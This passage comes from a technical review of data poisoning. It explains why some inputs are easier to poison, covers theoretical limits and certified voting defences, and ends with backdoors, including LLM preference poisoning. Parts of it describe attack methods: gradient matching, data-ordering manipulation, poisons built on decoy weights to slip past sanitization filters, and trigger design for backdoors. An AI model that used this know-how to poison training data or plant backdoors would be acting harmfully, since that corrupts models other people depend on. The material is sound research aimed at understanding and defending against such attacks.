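The study also patched clean activations into the poisoned models at the last position of the prompt. This restored up to 56.8% of the reversed preferences, with the largest effects in layers 29 to 36 of the same model. Part of this late peak results from the method. A late patch brings in the result of nearly all the clean model's computation, whereas after an early patch many poisoned layers still run and can draw on unpatched activations at other positions. The peak therefore doesn't show that training changed the late layers most. CKA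 fell in both the earliest and the final layers, although patching the early layers had little effect.

This still differs considerably from a single-target attack on a classifier. The training texts state the falsehood outright and repeat it in many forms, whereas a clean-label poison never shows the target with a wrong label. The damage was also much broader. In the largest model, accuracy on a test of commonsense reasoning fell from 58% to an average between 31% and 37%, depending on the share of false texts.

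### An experiment that would separate the two routes

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have applied these interventions to trigger-free poisoning of a single target. Backdoors are easier to study because researchers can compare the same model with and without the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026), for example, tests backdoors that make a language model switch languages. It removes candidate features from prompts with the trigger to see whether the switching stops, and adds them to prompts without the trigger to see whether it starts. A single unaltered target has no trigger to add or remove, so researchers have to compare different models instead.

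A direct test could use gradient matching or MetaPoison on CIFAR-10, with a standard ResNet-18 and many different targets:

1. Train pairs of networks from the same random weights, with the same batch order and the same crops and flips. One network gets the poisons, and the other gets the original versions of those images.
2. Build combined networks that take their first $k$ layers from the clean model and the rest from the poisoned one, for every $k$. Do the same the other way round.
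3. Recalculate each combined network's normalisation statistics on clean images, and check its accuracy on ordinary test images. A network that has lost much of its accuracy says little about the target.
4. Record the target's score for the poison class minus its score for the correct class.
5. Reset the poisoned model's final layer, retrain it on clean data, and record the target's score again.

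If the target keeps the wrong label when the poisoned features are combined with either a clean or a retrained final layer, the moved representation is enough to cause the error. If the target also returns to its own class when clean features are combined with the poisoned final layer, the movement is necessary too. If the poison instead turned the decision boundary, the target should return to its own class in the first case and keep the wrong label in the second. The values of $k$ at which the label changes would show where the movement arises, which the layer-by-layer pictures of Huang and colleagues cannot show.

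The experiment also needs controls. Two training runs can differ for reasons unrelated to the attack, so some pairs of runs should use random pixel changes of the same size as the poisons'. Repeating the measurements on failed attacks and on other images of the target's class would show whether the effect is specific to successful poisoning. The experiment also needs many random starts, because the same poisons can work on some networks and fail on others, as they did in the 72 networks that Huang and colleagues trained with a 0.5% budget.

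For pretrained victims, the same design is simpler because both runs start from one trained network, and a researcher can add the freezing test under identical settings. Networks trained from scratch may become too different for layer replacement to work. If so, the clean and poisoned runs could share the first part of training and then separate, with the separation point varied across several epochs. This would show how the route depends on when the poisons are introduced, but poisons introduced late might have different effects from those present from the start. The computation is feasible, since Xu and colleagues trained 7,200 poisoned networks to compare targets.

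## Why are some inputs easier to poison than others, and how many poisons are needed?

Xu and colleagues used gradient matching to run 900 attacks on images of aeroplanes, poisoning 1% of the training data in each. More than half of the attacks worked on every network, but about a sixth worked less than 40% of the time. They also tried to predict which targets are easy to poison using only clean models, so that a defender could protect those targets first.

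### Predictions that change during training

Their first hypothesis is that inputs that are hard to classify are easy to poison. If a clean network's prediction for an image keeps changing during training, the image probably lies near a decision boundary, where a small push may be enough. To measure this, they train $M$ clean networks from different random weights for $N$ epochs and check each network's prediction after every epoch. The ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA) is the share of these predictions that are correct:

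$$\text{EPA}=\frac{\#\{(m,n):\; f_{m,n}(x^t)=y^t\}}{M\,N}.$$

Here $f_{m,n}(x^t)$ is the label that network $m$ gives the target after epoch $n$, and $y^t$ is the correct label. The numerator counts the combinations of network and epoch where the two labels match. On CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues used 100 networks and 40 epochs, so each image's EPA is an average over 4,000 predictions. A defender who doesn't know the correct label can instead use the share of predictions that give the most common label. That label was correct for 99.55% of the test images in the top fifth by this share.

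In each of the ten classes, they then attacked the 50 images with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest, using every possible poison class. For aeroplanes, 47.28% of attacks on the stable, high-EPA images succeeded, compared with 93.83% on the unstable, low-EPA ones.

Mistakes that networks make without poisoning can't explain most of the gap in attack success between stable and unstable images. Clean networks misclassify some of the unstable images, and an attack counts as a success if the wrong label happens to be the poison class. But a network gives an image only one label, so averaged over nine poison classes, unpoisoned networks would "succeed" at most 11% of the time. In last-layer training, Xu and colleagues also left out any image that a clean model misclassified at the end of training, and the gap remained. Bullseye Polytope succeeded on 49.8% of the stable targets and 94.7%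 of the unstable ones, while feature collision succeeded on 1.2% and 28.4%, respectively.

A network's final confidence is a poor substitute for EPA. In attacks that tried to turn aeroplanes into birds, Xu and colleagues compared very stable images with slightly less stable ones that the finished network classified correctly with at least 98% confidence. The network was slightly more confident on average about the less stable images (0.9999, against 0.9985 for the very stable ones), yet attacks on them succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 47% for the very stable images.

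Confidence may still be informative over a wider range. Shafahi and colleagues attacked the 50 aeroplanes that their small AlexNet classified correctly with the least confidence, using 50 poisons for each. They succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 53% for randomly chosen aeroplanes. With so few trials, the difference could be due to chance, but they give two reasons to expect it. An outlier lies far from most training examples, so the boundary near it can move without affecting many other predictions. A target close to the boundary also needs a smaller change to the classifier.

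It is less clear why the training history should matter when the final confidence is high. Perhaps networks learn to classify such a target late, from a few unusual training images that resemble it, as in Feldman and Zhang's long tail theory. Poisons would then have to outweigh only those few images. Xu and colleagues did not measure how many training images supported each prediction.

### Where the measure fails

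EPA is less useful for a typical target than a comparison of the two extremes suggests. In a random sample of 200 aeroplanes, its correlation with the success rate of gradient matching was only −0.144, which accounts for about 2% of the variation. For Bullseye Polytope, the correlation was −0.511, which accounts for about 26%. The correlation may be weaker for gradient matching partly because that attack succeeds on most aeroplanes at a 1% budget, which leaves little variation to predict.

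The gap between stable and unstable targets is wider when less of the training set is poisoned. With 1% poisoned, attacks on dog images succeeded 96% of the time for stable images and 99% for unstable ones. With 0.1% poisoned, the rates were 26% and 66%.

EPA also failed to predict which images were easier to poison on TinyImageNet. For one poison class, gradient matching succeeded on 65.6% of attempts against high-EPA images, 84.4% against medium-EPA images and only 25.0% against low-EPA images. The ranking differed for other combinations of attack and poison class. Xu and colleagues attribute this to underfitting, because the dataset has only 500 training images per class and predictions fluctuate for many reasons. The number of classes may also matter, since with 200 classes an unstable image could receive many wrong labels, only one of which counts as a success.

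On CIFAR-10, extra poisons did not fully make up for a stable target. Xu and colleagues attacked the ten images with the highest EPA and the ten with the lowest, using different numbers of poisons. Fifty poisons succeeded 70% of the time on the unstable images. The stable images needed 750 poisons to reach the same rate, and 2,500 poisons raised it only to 72.5%. They conclude that the difficulty is largely a property of the target. But this test used only gradient matching, so the plateau may partly reflect that attack's limits.

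### How far the weights have to move

EPA doesn't depend on the poison class, although success does. For photographs of ships, the average success rate was 67% for the hardest poison class and 93% for the easiest. Xu and colleagues therefore add a measure they call the poisoning distance. They start from clean weights $w_c$, take one gradient step on the target with the poison class as its label, and find the smallest step size that changes the prediction to that class:

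$$\delta=\min\{\eta>0:\; f(x^t;\,w_c-\eta\,g)=y^p\},\qquad g=\nabla_w\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(w_c).$$

Since $g$ is the adversarial gradient, $\delta$ measures how far the weights must move in the direction that gradient matching is designed to imitate. Computing $\delta$ for all nine poison classes takes about a second.

A first-order calculation shows what makes this distance short. Suppose there are two classes, and the target's score is $-a$, where a positive score means the poison class. If $q$ is the current probability of the poison class, a step of size $\eta$ raises the score by about $\eta(1-q)\|\nabla_w f(x^t)\|^2$, so

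$$\delta\approx\frac{a}{(1-q)\,\|\nabla_w f(x^t)\|^2}.$$

With $a=4$ and a gradient of length 10, $\delta$ is about 0.041. Doubling the gradient's length lowers $\delta$ to about 0.010 without changing the network's confidence. A target can therefore be easy to poison because it is close to the boundary or because its score responds strongly to changes in the weights. Final confidence reflects only closeness to the boundary, which may be one reason it predicts success so poorly.

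For eight of the ten target classes, the average distance was shorter for the easiest poison class than for the hardest. For ships, it was 0.085 for the easiest and 0.119 for the hardest. For horses, the order was reversed, at 0.137 and 0.106. The differences were usually smaller than the variation between images within a class, so the measure is more reliable for averages than for single targets. It still separated easy from hard targets among those with similar EPA, where EPA itself was less useful.

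### Cancelling the clean gradient

The poisoning distance ignores the clean training data, which can pull the weights back after every step. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, work out how many poisons it takes to hold the weights in place. Suppose the attacker wants training to end at particular weights $w$. Training can stay there only if the total gradient is zero:

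$$g_{\text{clean}}(w)+\varepsilon\,g_{\text{poison}}(w)=0 .$$

Here $g_{\text{clean}}$ and $g_{\text{poison}}$ are the average gradients over the clean data and the poisons, and $\varepsilon$ is the number of poisons per clean example. With fewer poisons, each one needs a larger gradient in the relevant direction. For classifiers trained with cross-entropy, a poison's gradient has a limited size in that direction.

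Logistic regression, a linear two-class model trained with cross-entropy, shows where the limit comes from. Let $t$ be an example's score for its own label. The inner product of the weights with that example's gradient is then

$$\langle w,g\rangle=-\frac{t}{1+e^{t}} .$$

This inner product is never lower than about −0.278, which it reaches when $t$ is about 1.28. If the model fits the example much better than that, the example's gradient almost disappears. If the model misclassifies the example, $t$ is negative and the inner product is positive, so the example pushes towards smaller weights. When $\langle w,g_{\text{clean}}\rangle$ is positive, the clean data also push towards smaller weights, and the poisons have to cancel this push, so $\varepsilon$ must be at least $\langle w,g_{\text{clean}}\rangle/0.278$. For example, an inner product of 0.01 requires at least 3.6 poisons per 100 clean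 examples.

With $c$ classes, the corresponding threshold is

$$\tau=\max\left\{\frac{\langle w,g_{\text{clean}}(w)\rangle}{W\big((c-1)/e\big)},\,0\right\},$$

where $W(\cdot)$ is Lambert's function, the inverse of $xe^x$. The denominator is 0.278 for two classes and about 1.10 for ten. Linear regression with squared error has no such threshold, because a sufficiently extreme poison can produce a gradient of any size.

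Lu and colleagues developed the theorem for attacks that lower a model's overall accuracy. For ResNet-18 weights that lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 21.69 percentage points, their threshold was 1.29 poisons per clean example. They used the two-class denominator, and with the ten-class one the threshold would be about 0.33. Xu and colleagues applied the formula to the weights one gradient step away, where the network misclassifies a single target. Their average thresholds for the easiest and hardest poison classes ranged from 0.0004 to 0.0034, roughly a hundred times lower or more. This helps explain why so few poisons are enough for one target. The step hardly changes how well the network fits the clean data, so the poisons have little clean gradient to cancel.

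The threshold doesn't explain why some attacks fail. All these averages are below the 1% budget that Xu and colleagues used, yet many attacks at that budget failed. For neural networks, the theorem's condition is necessary but not sufficient. The theorem also allows the attacker to use any poisons, whereas clean-label poisons have to look normal. For an attack to work, training has to reach the chosen weights as well as stay there.

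The threshold also applies to only one particular set of weights. Other weights that give the same wrong label might need fewer poisons, so the threshold is not a strict minimum for misclassifying the target. Like the poisoning distance, it ranked the easiest and hardest poison classes correctly for eight of the ten target classes.

### Vulnerable groups

Groups of inputs also tend to be more vulnerable when a model can misclassify them and still fit the clean data well. The interactive article *Poisoning Attacks and Subpopulation Susceptibility* examines attacks on linear support vector machines, classifiers that separate two classes with as wide a gap as possible. The attacker adds poisons one at a time until the model misclassifies at least half of a chosen group.

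In artificial two-dimensional data, groups at the edge of a cluster were easy to attack. A group in the middle of a cluster needed more than 800 poisons, because any line that misclassifies it also misclassifies many of its neighbours. Difficulty correlated strongly with how much worse the attacker's intended model fitted the clean data than the original model did, but showed no clear relationship with group size.

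Real data showed a similar range. On US census records, used to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, an attack on people who had never married took 1,490 poisons, while one on divorced craft and repair workers took 281. Everyone in both groups earned less than that, and the clean model classified all of them correctly, so its accuracy on a group did not indicate how easy the group was to attack. Groups tended to be easier to attack when many otherwise similar people were high earners, but the number of poisons needed still differed greatly between groups that matched on this.

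These results support Shafahi and colleagues' first reason, that the boundary can move more easily where there are few other examples. However, they come from linear models and from attacks on whole groups. A deep network can make an exception in the middle of a cluster more easily than a linear model can.

### Limits for any attack

Learning theorists look for limits that hold whatever method the attacker uses. They assume the attacker sees the training set and the target, and can replace a share $\eta$ of the training examples with anything, including mislabelled copies of the target. They then ask how often this attacker can get a randomly drawn target misclassified. Because this attacker is stronger than a clean-label one, any guarantee against it also covers clean-label attacks that replace the same number of examples, but an attack that works in the theory may be impossible with clean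 labels.

*Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning* (Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, 2021) studies the realisable case, in which some classifier of the permitted type makes no errors. If the number of poisons grows more slowly than the training set, a suitable learner can make its error under attack as small as desired with enough data. This guarantee can fail if the attacker controls a fixed share of the data. For linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin, for example, the attacker can make the error approach 100% on some data.

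One of their results suggests a geometric reason for this vulnerability. If the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in $m$ dimensions, an attacker who controls a share of the data proportional to $1/\sqrt{m}$ can prevent reliable learning. In high dimensions, a typical point on a sphere of radius 1 lies about $1/\sqrt{m}$ from any given plane through the centre. In 2,048 dimensions this distance is about 0.022, so turning the plane by little more than one degree can put a typical point on the other side. Real feature vectors, however, are not spread evenly, and a trained network usually separates the classes by wider margins.

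In experiments on real data, Gao and colleagues also found that more accurate methods, such as convolutional networks, could be more vulnerable than less accurate ones, but the article on groups reports that attacks tended to be harder when the clean model was more accurate. These findings are compatible because Gao and colleagues compared different types of model, while the article compared different datasets using one type of model. A more flexible model can fit exceptions more easily, whereas a dataset with clearly separated classes leaves fewer weak points.

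*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) shows that the best possible error rate in the realisable case is $d\eta$, up to a constant factor. Here $d$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the permitted classifiers are. It is the largest number of inputs that they can label in every possible way.

Rare inputs show why no learner can do better. Suppose a type of input makes up a share $\eta$ of the data. An attacker with a budget of about $\eta$ can replace every example of that type, leaving the learner with no reliable information about its label. If the VC dimension is $d$, there can be about $d$ such types whose labels give no information about one another. Together they make up about $d\eta$ of the possible targets, and the attacker can choose the poisons after seeing which type the target belongs to. This argument also describes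 how an attack can work, and it fits the evidence that networks memorise rare images.

To show that a learner can achieve this rate, Hanneke and colleagues split the $n$ training examples into about $7\eta n$ groups, train a classifier on each, and take a majority vote. The attacker can alter at most $\eta n$ examples, and so affect at most a seventh of the groups. The vote can therefore be wrong only if at least 5/14 of the classifiers would misclassify the target even without poisons. Each group has about $1/(7\eta)$ examples, and a good learner trained on that many has an error proportional to $7d\eta$. The chance that at least 5/14 of the classifiers are wrong is at most 14/5 times this error, so it is also proportional to $d\eta$.

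The formula is too loose to be useful for deep networks. Their VC dimension $d$ is typically in the millions, so with a budget $\eta$ of 1%, $d\eta$ is far above 1, and no rate can exceed 1 anyway. The rate is also an average over targets, so it doesn't show why one aeroplane image is harder to poison than another.

### A limit for each input

In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjecture that if the most data-efficient learner needs $n$ clean examples to classify an input accurately, the number of poisons that any learner can withstand on that input is at most proportional to $N/n$, where $N$ is the size of the training set. With 50,000 training examples, the limit would be proportional to 250 for an input that needs 200 clean examples and to 10 for one that needs 5,000. The constant of proportionality is unknown in general, so these figures aren't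 predictions of how many poisons an attack would take.

If one example in $n$ is a poison, a random sample of $n$ examples contains one poison on average, so a learner that needs $n$ examples can no longer rely on getting a clean sample.

Wang and colleagues prove the relationship in several simple settings. In one, the label of each possible input is unrelated to all the others, so the learner can only memorise, and the attacker needs to change only the few examples of the target itself. In another, each class forms a round cloud of points. An input that is only slightly closer to the centre of its own class than to the centre of another class takes many clean examples to classify and tolerates few poisons. This fits the idea that targets near a boundary are easy to poison. However, the conjecture remains unproved for image classifiers, and it assumes an attacker who can both insert and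 remove examples and knows the distribution of the clean data.

### Uncertain labels and random learners

In the agnostic case, even the best permitted classifier makes some errors. Poisoning is then much more powerful, because the labels near a decision are partly random. In the simplest example, a learner sees 10,000 tosses of a fair coin and predicts one more toss by choosing whichever side came up more often. Without poisoning, it is wrong half the time. The attacker knows the result of the extra toss and may alter 1% of the training tosses, which is 100.

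The number of heads usually falls within 100 of 5,000, so the attacker can nearly always reverse the majority when necessary. The learner is then wrong about 98% of the time. Any other fixed rule has a similar weakness, because its prediction must switch from tails to heads somewhere as the coin's bias changes. Hanneke and colleagues use this idea to show that an attacker can force a deterministic learner to make at least about twice as many errors as the best permitted classifier.

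The attacker does much less damage if the learner instead draws 100 of the 10,000 tosses at random and predicts their majority. On average only one of the 100 is a poison, while the number of heads varies by about five from sample to sample. The poisons therefore raise the error only from 50% to about 58%.

*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) extends this to general classifiers. Its learner picks a classifier at random, favouring those with lower training error, so changing a small share of the data only slightly changes the chance of picking each one. The learner's error exceeds that of the best permitted classifier by an amount proportional to $\sqrt{d\eta}$, apart from logarithmic factors, and no learner can do substantially better. With $d=1$ and a 1% poisoning budget ($\eta=0.01$), $\sqrt{d\eta}$ is 0.1, while $d\eta$, the rate for the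 realisable case, is 0.01.

The protection remains even if the attacker sees the learner's random numbers before choosing the poisons. Chornomaz and colleagues show that any guarantee against an attacker who can't see them is also possible against one who can. This is because the distribution of the data doesn't depend on the random numbers.

Ordinary network training is also random, since the starting weights and batch order vary. But this randomness doesn't guarantee that a small change to the data has only a small effect on the probability of each prediction. In more than half of Xu and colleagues' attacks on aeroplane images, all eight random starts led to the same wrong label.

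### Certifying a prediction by vote

Voting can also guarantee that a particular prediction withstands a given number of poisons. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) turns this into a practical defence. A fixed rule assigns each training example to one of $k$ groups based on the example's content. The defender trains a separate network on each group, without randomness, and the networks vote on each input's label. Inserting or removing one example changes only one group and so at most one vote.

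A changed vote can take one vote from the winner and give it to a rival, which narrows the gap between them by two. If the winner has $v_1$ votes and its closest rival has $v_2$, the prediction can't change as long as the number of insertions and removals is at most

$$\left\lfloor\frac{v_1-v_2-b}{2}\right\rfloor,$$

where $b$ is 1 if the rival would win a tie and 0 otherwise. Suppose a defender splits CIFAR-10 into 250 groups of about 200 images each. For a photograph of a bird, 130 networks vote "bird", 70 vote "dog" and 50 vote for other classes. "Bird" comes before "dog" in the list of classes and so wins a tie, which makes the guaranteed number 60/2 = 30.

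| Networks switched from "bird" to "dog" | Votes for "bird" | Votes for "dog" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 | 70 | Bird |
| 30 | 100 | 100 | Bird (tie) |
| 31 | 99 | 101 | Dog |

Altering an existing image counts as one removal and one insertion, because the altered image may be put in a different group. The guarantee therefore covers 15 altered images, or 0.03% of the training set. Most attacks on CIFAR-10 have a budget of 1%, or 500 images.

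Levine and Feizi could guarantee at least half of the test predictions against more than 500 inserted images on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, but against only nine on CIFAR-10. The main difficulty is that each network is trained on only a small part of the data. Splitting the data into more groups limits the effect of each poison, but it also makes the individual networks less accurate and their votes more divided. Wang and colleagues improved the networks by training them on more varied alterations of the images. This let them use more groups at the same accuracy and roughly doubled the number of poisons the vote could withstand on CIFAR-10.

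The guarantee holds for every possible attack, including clean-label ones, because it doesn't depend on how a poison changes a network. For the same reason, it doesn't explain how poisoning works. It is calculated for the worst case, in which every affected network switches its vote to the closest rival. A real poison might change no votes, so reversing a prediction may take many more poisons than the calculation suggests. The guarantee also covers only whether the prediction stays the same, not whether it is correct, and it doesn't apply to a single network trained on all the data.

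## Why does the training loss not explain the effect?

One explanation based only on the training loss is that the model gets the target wrong because the victim trains it to fit the poisons. Much of this is true. A poison changes the weights only because training reduces the error on it, and retraining without the poisons usually puts the target back in its own class. If the attacker can insert a mislabelled copy of the target, the training loss explains nearly all of the effect, since it then includes the error on the target.

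In a clean-label attack, no term of the training loss includes the target. Fitting the poisons therefore leads to the wrong prediction only if something connects the two. The small AlexNet, for example, fitted its single colliding poison and still classified the target correctly.

### Different solutions with the same loss

In the three-dimensional example, a model can fit the training set exactly and still classify the target either way. The training set has a clean point at (1, 0, 0), labelled +1, and a poison at (0.6, 0.8, 0.1), labelled −1. The target, at (0.6, 0.8, 0), belongs to class +1. Weights $(1, a, b)$ fit both training points exactly whenever $0.8a+0.1b=-1.6$. They give the target a score of $0.6+0.8a$, which equals $-1-0.1b$ and can take any value because $b$ can be any number.

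| Weights | Training loss | Length of weight vector | Target's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1.97, −0.25) | 0 | 2.2 | −0.975 |
| (1, −0.75, −10) | 0 | 10.1 | 0 |
| (1, 0, −16) | 0 | 16.0 | 0.6 |

Gradient descent on the squared error, starting from zero, ends at the smallest solution, (1, −1.97, −0.25), which puts the target in the wrong class. With the same data, loss and training algorithm, starting from (0, 0, −16) leads to (1, 0, −16), and the target keeps its correct class. Those starting weights already give the poison a score of −1.6, so fitting both points only requires raising the first weight to 1.

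Keeping the weights small helps the attacker here because the poison and the target share a large second coordinate and differ only in the small third coordinate. Lowering the poison's score through the second coordinate requires a weight of about −2, which also lowers the target's score. Lowering it through the third coordinate alone requires a weight of −16.

The same thing can happen when every poison has its correct label. *Robust learning under clean-label attack* (Blum, Hanneke and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, all in the negative class. Each permitted classifier labels one interval positive and everything else negative. One learning rule chooses the smallest interval that fits the training data, which is empty if there are no positive examples. Another chooses the largest interval that contains no negative example. Both rules always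 fit the training data without error.

Suppose the training examples are at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.7. The largest-interval rule labels the widest gap, from 0.7 to 1, as positive, so it correctly labels a target at 0.6 as negative. The attacker then adds three correctly labelled examples at 0.1, 0.4 and 0.85. The widest gap is now from 0.5 to 0.7, so the rule misclassifies the target. If the inputs are evenly spread, its overall error rate still falls from 30% to 20%. The smallest-interval rule classifies everything correctly before and after the attack.

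With enough such poisons, an attacker can make the largest-interval rule misclassify any input outside the training set. The smallest-interval rule is vulnerable only on a share of inputs that shrinks roughly as $1/m$, where $m$ is the number of training examples. Both rules have zero training error, so training error does not determine how vulnerable a rule is.

Blum and colleagues also point out that correctly labelled poisons can change a prediction only if the classifiers that fit the clean data disagree about the target. In a simple model, this limit can rule out an attack on many inputs. It gives little protection to a large network, which can fit almost any set of labels, so the classifiers that fit its training data disagree about nearly every input outside that data.

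### Which solution training reaches

Researchers call an optimiser's tendency towards particular solutions its implicit bias. For example, gradient descent tends towards small weights under squared error. According to the summary of this theory in *From Geometry to Generalization* (2026), the weights keep growing under cross-entropy, but if a linear classifier can separate the training data, their direction settles on the boundary with the widest gap between the classes. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (2026) notes that this result requires suitable conditions on the loss and the step size.

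Adam, a widely used optimiser that scales each weight's steps by the recent size of its gradients, has a different bias from gradient descent. Among all classifiers that give every training example a score of at least 1 in favour of its label, gradient descent tends towards the direction of the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, while an idealised version of Adam tends towards the direction of the one whose largest weight is smallest.

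These two classifiers can disagree about a new input. Suppose the training points are (2, 1), labelled +1, and (−2, −1), labelled −1. Gradient descent tends towards the direction of (0.4, 0.2), and Adam towards the direction of (0.33, 0.33). Both weight vectors give the training points scores of 1 and −1, so they have the same training loss. But the first gives an input at (1, −1.5) a score of 0.1, and the second gives it −0.17.

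*The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) extends the result for Adam to a class of neural networks whose outputs scale in a regular way with their weights. Batch size can also affect which classifier Adam reaches. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs datasets on which Adam reaches the same classifier as gradient descent when it processes one example at a time, but not when it processes the whole dataset at every step.

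Earlier training also affects the classifier. Adam includes a small constant that prevents division by zero, and late in training, when gradients are tiny, this constant makes its steps resemble those of gradient descent. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026) finds that when this change happens, the classifier is still close to the one that Adam usually tends towards. The solution the optimiser has reached therefore can't be determined from its current steps.

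Different biases can greatly affect accuracy. *From Geometry to Generalization* cites specially constructed problems in which gradient descent and adaptive methods such as Adam fit the same training data but have sharply different test errors.

This theory is still far from a full account of deep networks. *Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data* (2025) states that its guarantees cover only linear models and separable data. For the networks the theory covers, training generally approaches a solution that small changes can't improve, but that solution may not have the widest gap.

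An optimiser with a different bias might not protect the target either. In the three-dimensional example, the solution that minimises the largest weight in magnitude is (1, −1.78, −1.78), which gives the target a score of −0.82. To measure how much the optimiser matters in practice, one could train networks on the same poisons from the same starting weights, changing only the optimiser, and compare their predictions for the target.

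### The order of the training data

Even with a fixed optimiser, the result can depend on the order in which the model receives the examples. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, study an attacker who controls only this order. After one pass through $N$ batches with step size $\eta$, the weights are approximately

$$w_{N+1}\;\approx\; w_1-\eta\sum_{j}g_j+\eta^2\sum_{j}\sum_{k<j}H_j\,g_k ,$$

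where $g_j$ is the gradient of the loss on batch $j$ and $H_j$ is its Hessian, both at the starting weights $w_1$. The first sum is the same for any order. The second depends on the order, because each batch's gradient depends on where the earlier batches have moved the weights.

For example, take a model with one weight that starts at 0, and a step size of 0.1. Batch A has the loss $(w-1)^2/2$ and batch B has the loss $2(w+1)^2$. Training on A then B gives a weight of −0.34, while training on B then A gives −0.26. In a linear model that starts from zero and fits its data exactly, such differences disappear by the end of training because every order leads to the same smallest solution, but this is not guaranteed in a deep network.

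Shumailov and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-100. With ordinary training, the training loss rounded to 0.00 and test accuracy was 75.56%. When they sorted the batches from highest to lowest loss, the training loss again rounded to 0.00, but test accuracy was only 51.48%.

This is good evidence that networks with the same training loss can differ greatly, but not that the order of the batches caused the difference. In the sorted run, the network saw the same random crops and rotations of each image in every epoch, whereas ordinary training generates new ones. When Shumailov and colleagues drew new crops and batches in every epoch and sorted the batches by loss, accuracy was between 72.4% and 74.9%. This is close to the accuracy of ordinary training, given the standard deviation of 1 to 3 percentage points that they report.

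Sorting individual images had a larger effect because it put easy and hard images into separate batches. Even with new crops in every epoch, test accuracy fell to between 56.6% and 62.4%. However, the training loss in these runs was also higher, between 0.07 and 0.21, so the models being compared did not fit the training data equally well.

Another experiment by Shumailov and colleagues is closer to targeted poisoning. They first trained networks normally for ten epochs, then chose a random image and a wrong label for it. They calculated the gradient of a batch that would teach the network this label, searched for a batch of ordinary training images with a similar gradient, and trained on those images instead. This is a form of gradient matching that selects existing, correctly labelled images instead of changing pixels.

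ResNet-18 and VGG-11 gave the chosen image the wrong label after three to five such batches, MobileNet after about ten and VGG-16 after about 50. After 95 batches, the networks had lost at most 10% of their accuracy. Since the attacker could repeat some images and leave out others, the attack changed how much each image counted as well as the order of the images. The experiment also measured the prediction soon after the intervention, and further ordinary training might reverse the error. But it shows that ordinary images can cause a wrong prediction if they produce suitable gradients at the right time.

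### Poisons that the model fits well

If a high loss were what made poisons effective, a defender could find them by their loss. A common filter trains a model on all the data, discards the examples it fits worst, and trains again on the rest. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, show how an attacker can evade it. One of their attacks has two steps:

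1. Choose "decoy" weights that fit the clean training data well but make many errors on test data.
2. Find poisons that would make training end at these weights, allowing only poisons that have a low loss under them.

Once the victim's model has reached the decoy weights, it fits the poisons well, so the filter has no basis for removing them. The attacker can also place many poisons close together. Fitting one of them then fits them all, which reduces the training loss more. Koh and colleagues prove that, for two common types of linear classifier, the attacker needs only two distinct poison points, one in each class, provided that the filter's limits are fixed in advance and have a simple shape.

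Attacks that added 3% poisoned data raised a spam filter's test error from 3% to 24% and a film review classifier's from 12% to 29%. They evaded several kinds of data filter, including those based on loss, nearest neighbours and distance from the class average.

These were attacks on the overall accuracy of linear models, so the figures don't carry over to a single target in a deep network, but the idea of decoy weights does. For a single target, the decoy only has to misclassify one input, so it departs much less from the clean model. In networks, filtering by loss also missed most of the effective gradient-matched poisons, and methods that trace predictions through loss gradients give low scores to poisons the network fits well. The target's own loss is also a poor guide, since a clean model's final confidence in the target's label does little to predict how easily an attack will succeed.

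A model that fits the poisons better can even be damaged less. Koh and colleagues found that penalising large weights more strongly could make a model easier to attack, because the model became less able to fit the few poisons separately. This happened even though a stronger penalty should limit the influence of any one example.

Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, describe a similar effect in backdoor attacks. They varied the strength of the trigger in the training images but always tested the models with a trigger of the same strength. As the training trigger got stronger, the poisons became easier to fit and accuracy on clean images kept increasing, but the attack's success rate rose and then fell. They proved versions of this for linear models and observed the same pattern in ResNet-18 networks trained on two CIFAR-10 classes at a 5% poisoning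 rate.

A simple calculation shows why success falls. Suppose the model has to raise a poison's score by 2 and does so only through the trigger. If the trigger has strength $\alpha$ in training, the model needs a weight of $2/\alpha$. A test trigger of strength 0.5 then raises the score by $1/\alpha$, which is 2 if $\alpha$ is 0.5 but only 0.25 if $\alpha$ is 4. The model fits the poisons equally well in both cases. (If the training trigger is very weak, the model has trouble distinguishing it from ordinary variation, so the attack fails for a different reason.)

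Flynn and colleagues also found that the attack worked best when the trigger lay along a direction where clean data vary little. This fits the minimum-norm formula, in which a poison acts only through directions that the clean data do not constrain.

The loss on the poisons matters mainly while training is reducing it. By the end of training, an effective poison's loss may be as low as any clean example's.

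### Curvature in the weights and in the input

A defender could also use the Hessian to check how sharply the training loss curves around the final weights. Some earlier studies argued that backdoors make this curvature unusually sharp in a few directions. But another group produced backdoors with curvature up to 100 times smaller by editing a network's weights directly instead of poisoning its data.

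Granziol and Flynn (2025), in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, explain why the loss's curvature with respect to the weights is a poor sign of poisoning. In linear regression, the Hessian is $X^{\top}X$, where $X$ holds the training inputs, so it doesn't depend on the labels. A small change to a small share of the inputs therefore changes the curvature only slightly, however much it changes the model's predictions.

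In the three-dimensional example, if the poison had the label +1 instead of −1, the curvature of the training loss would be exactly the same. But the target's score would be 0.994, and the model would classify it correctly.

Curvature in the input describes how sharply the loss on an image curves when the pixels change and the weights stay fixed. Granziol and Flynn found that a backdoor in a simple classifier of handwritten digits substantially increased the largest curvature in the input but only marginally increased the largest curvature in the weights.

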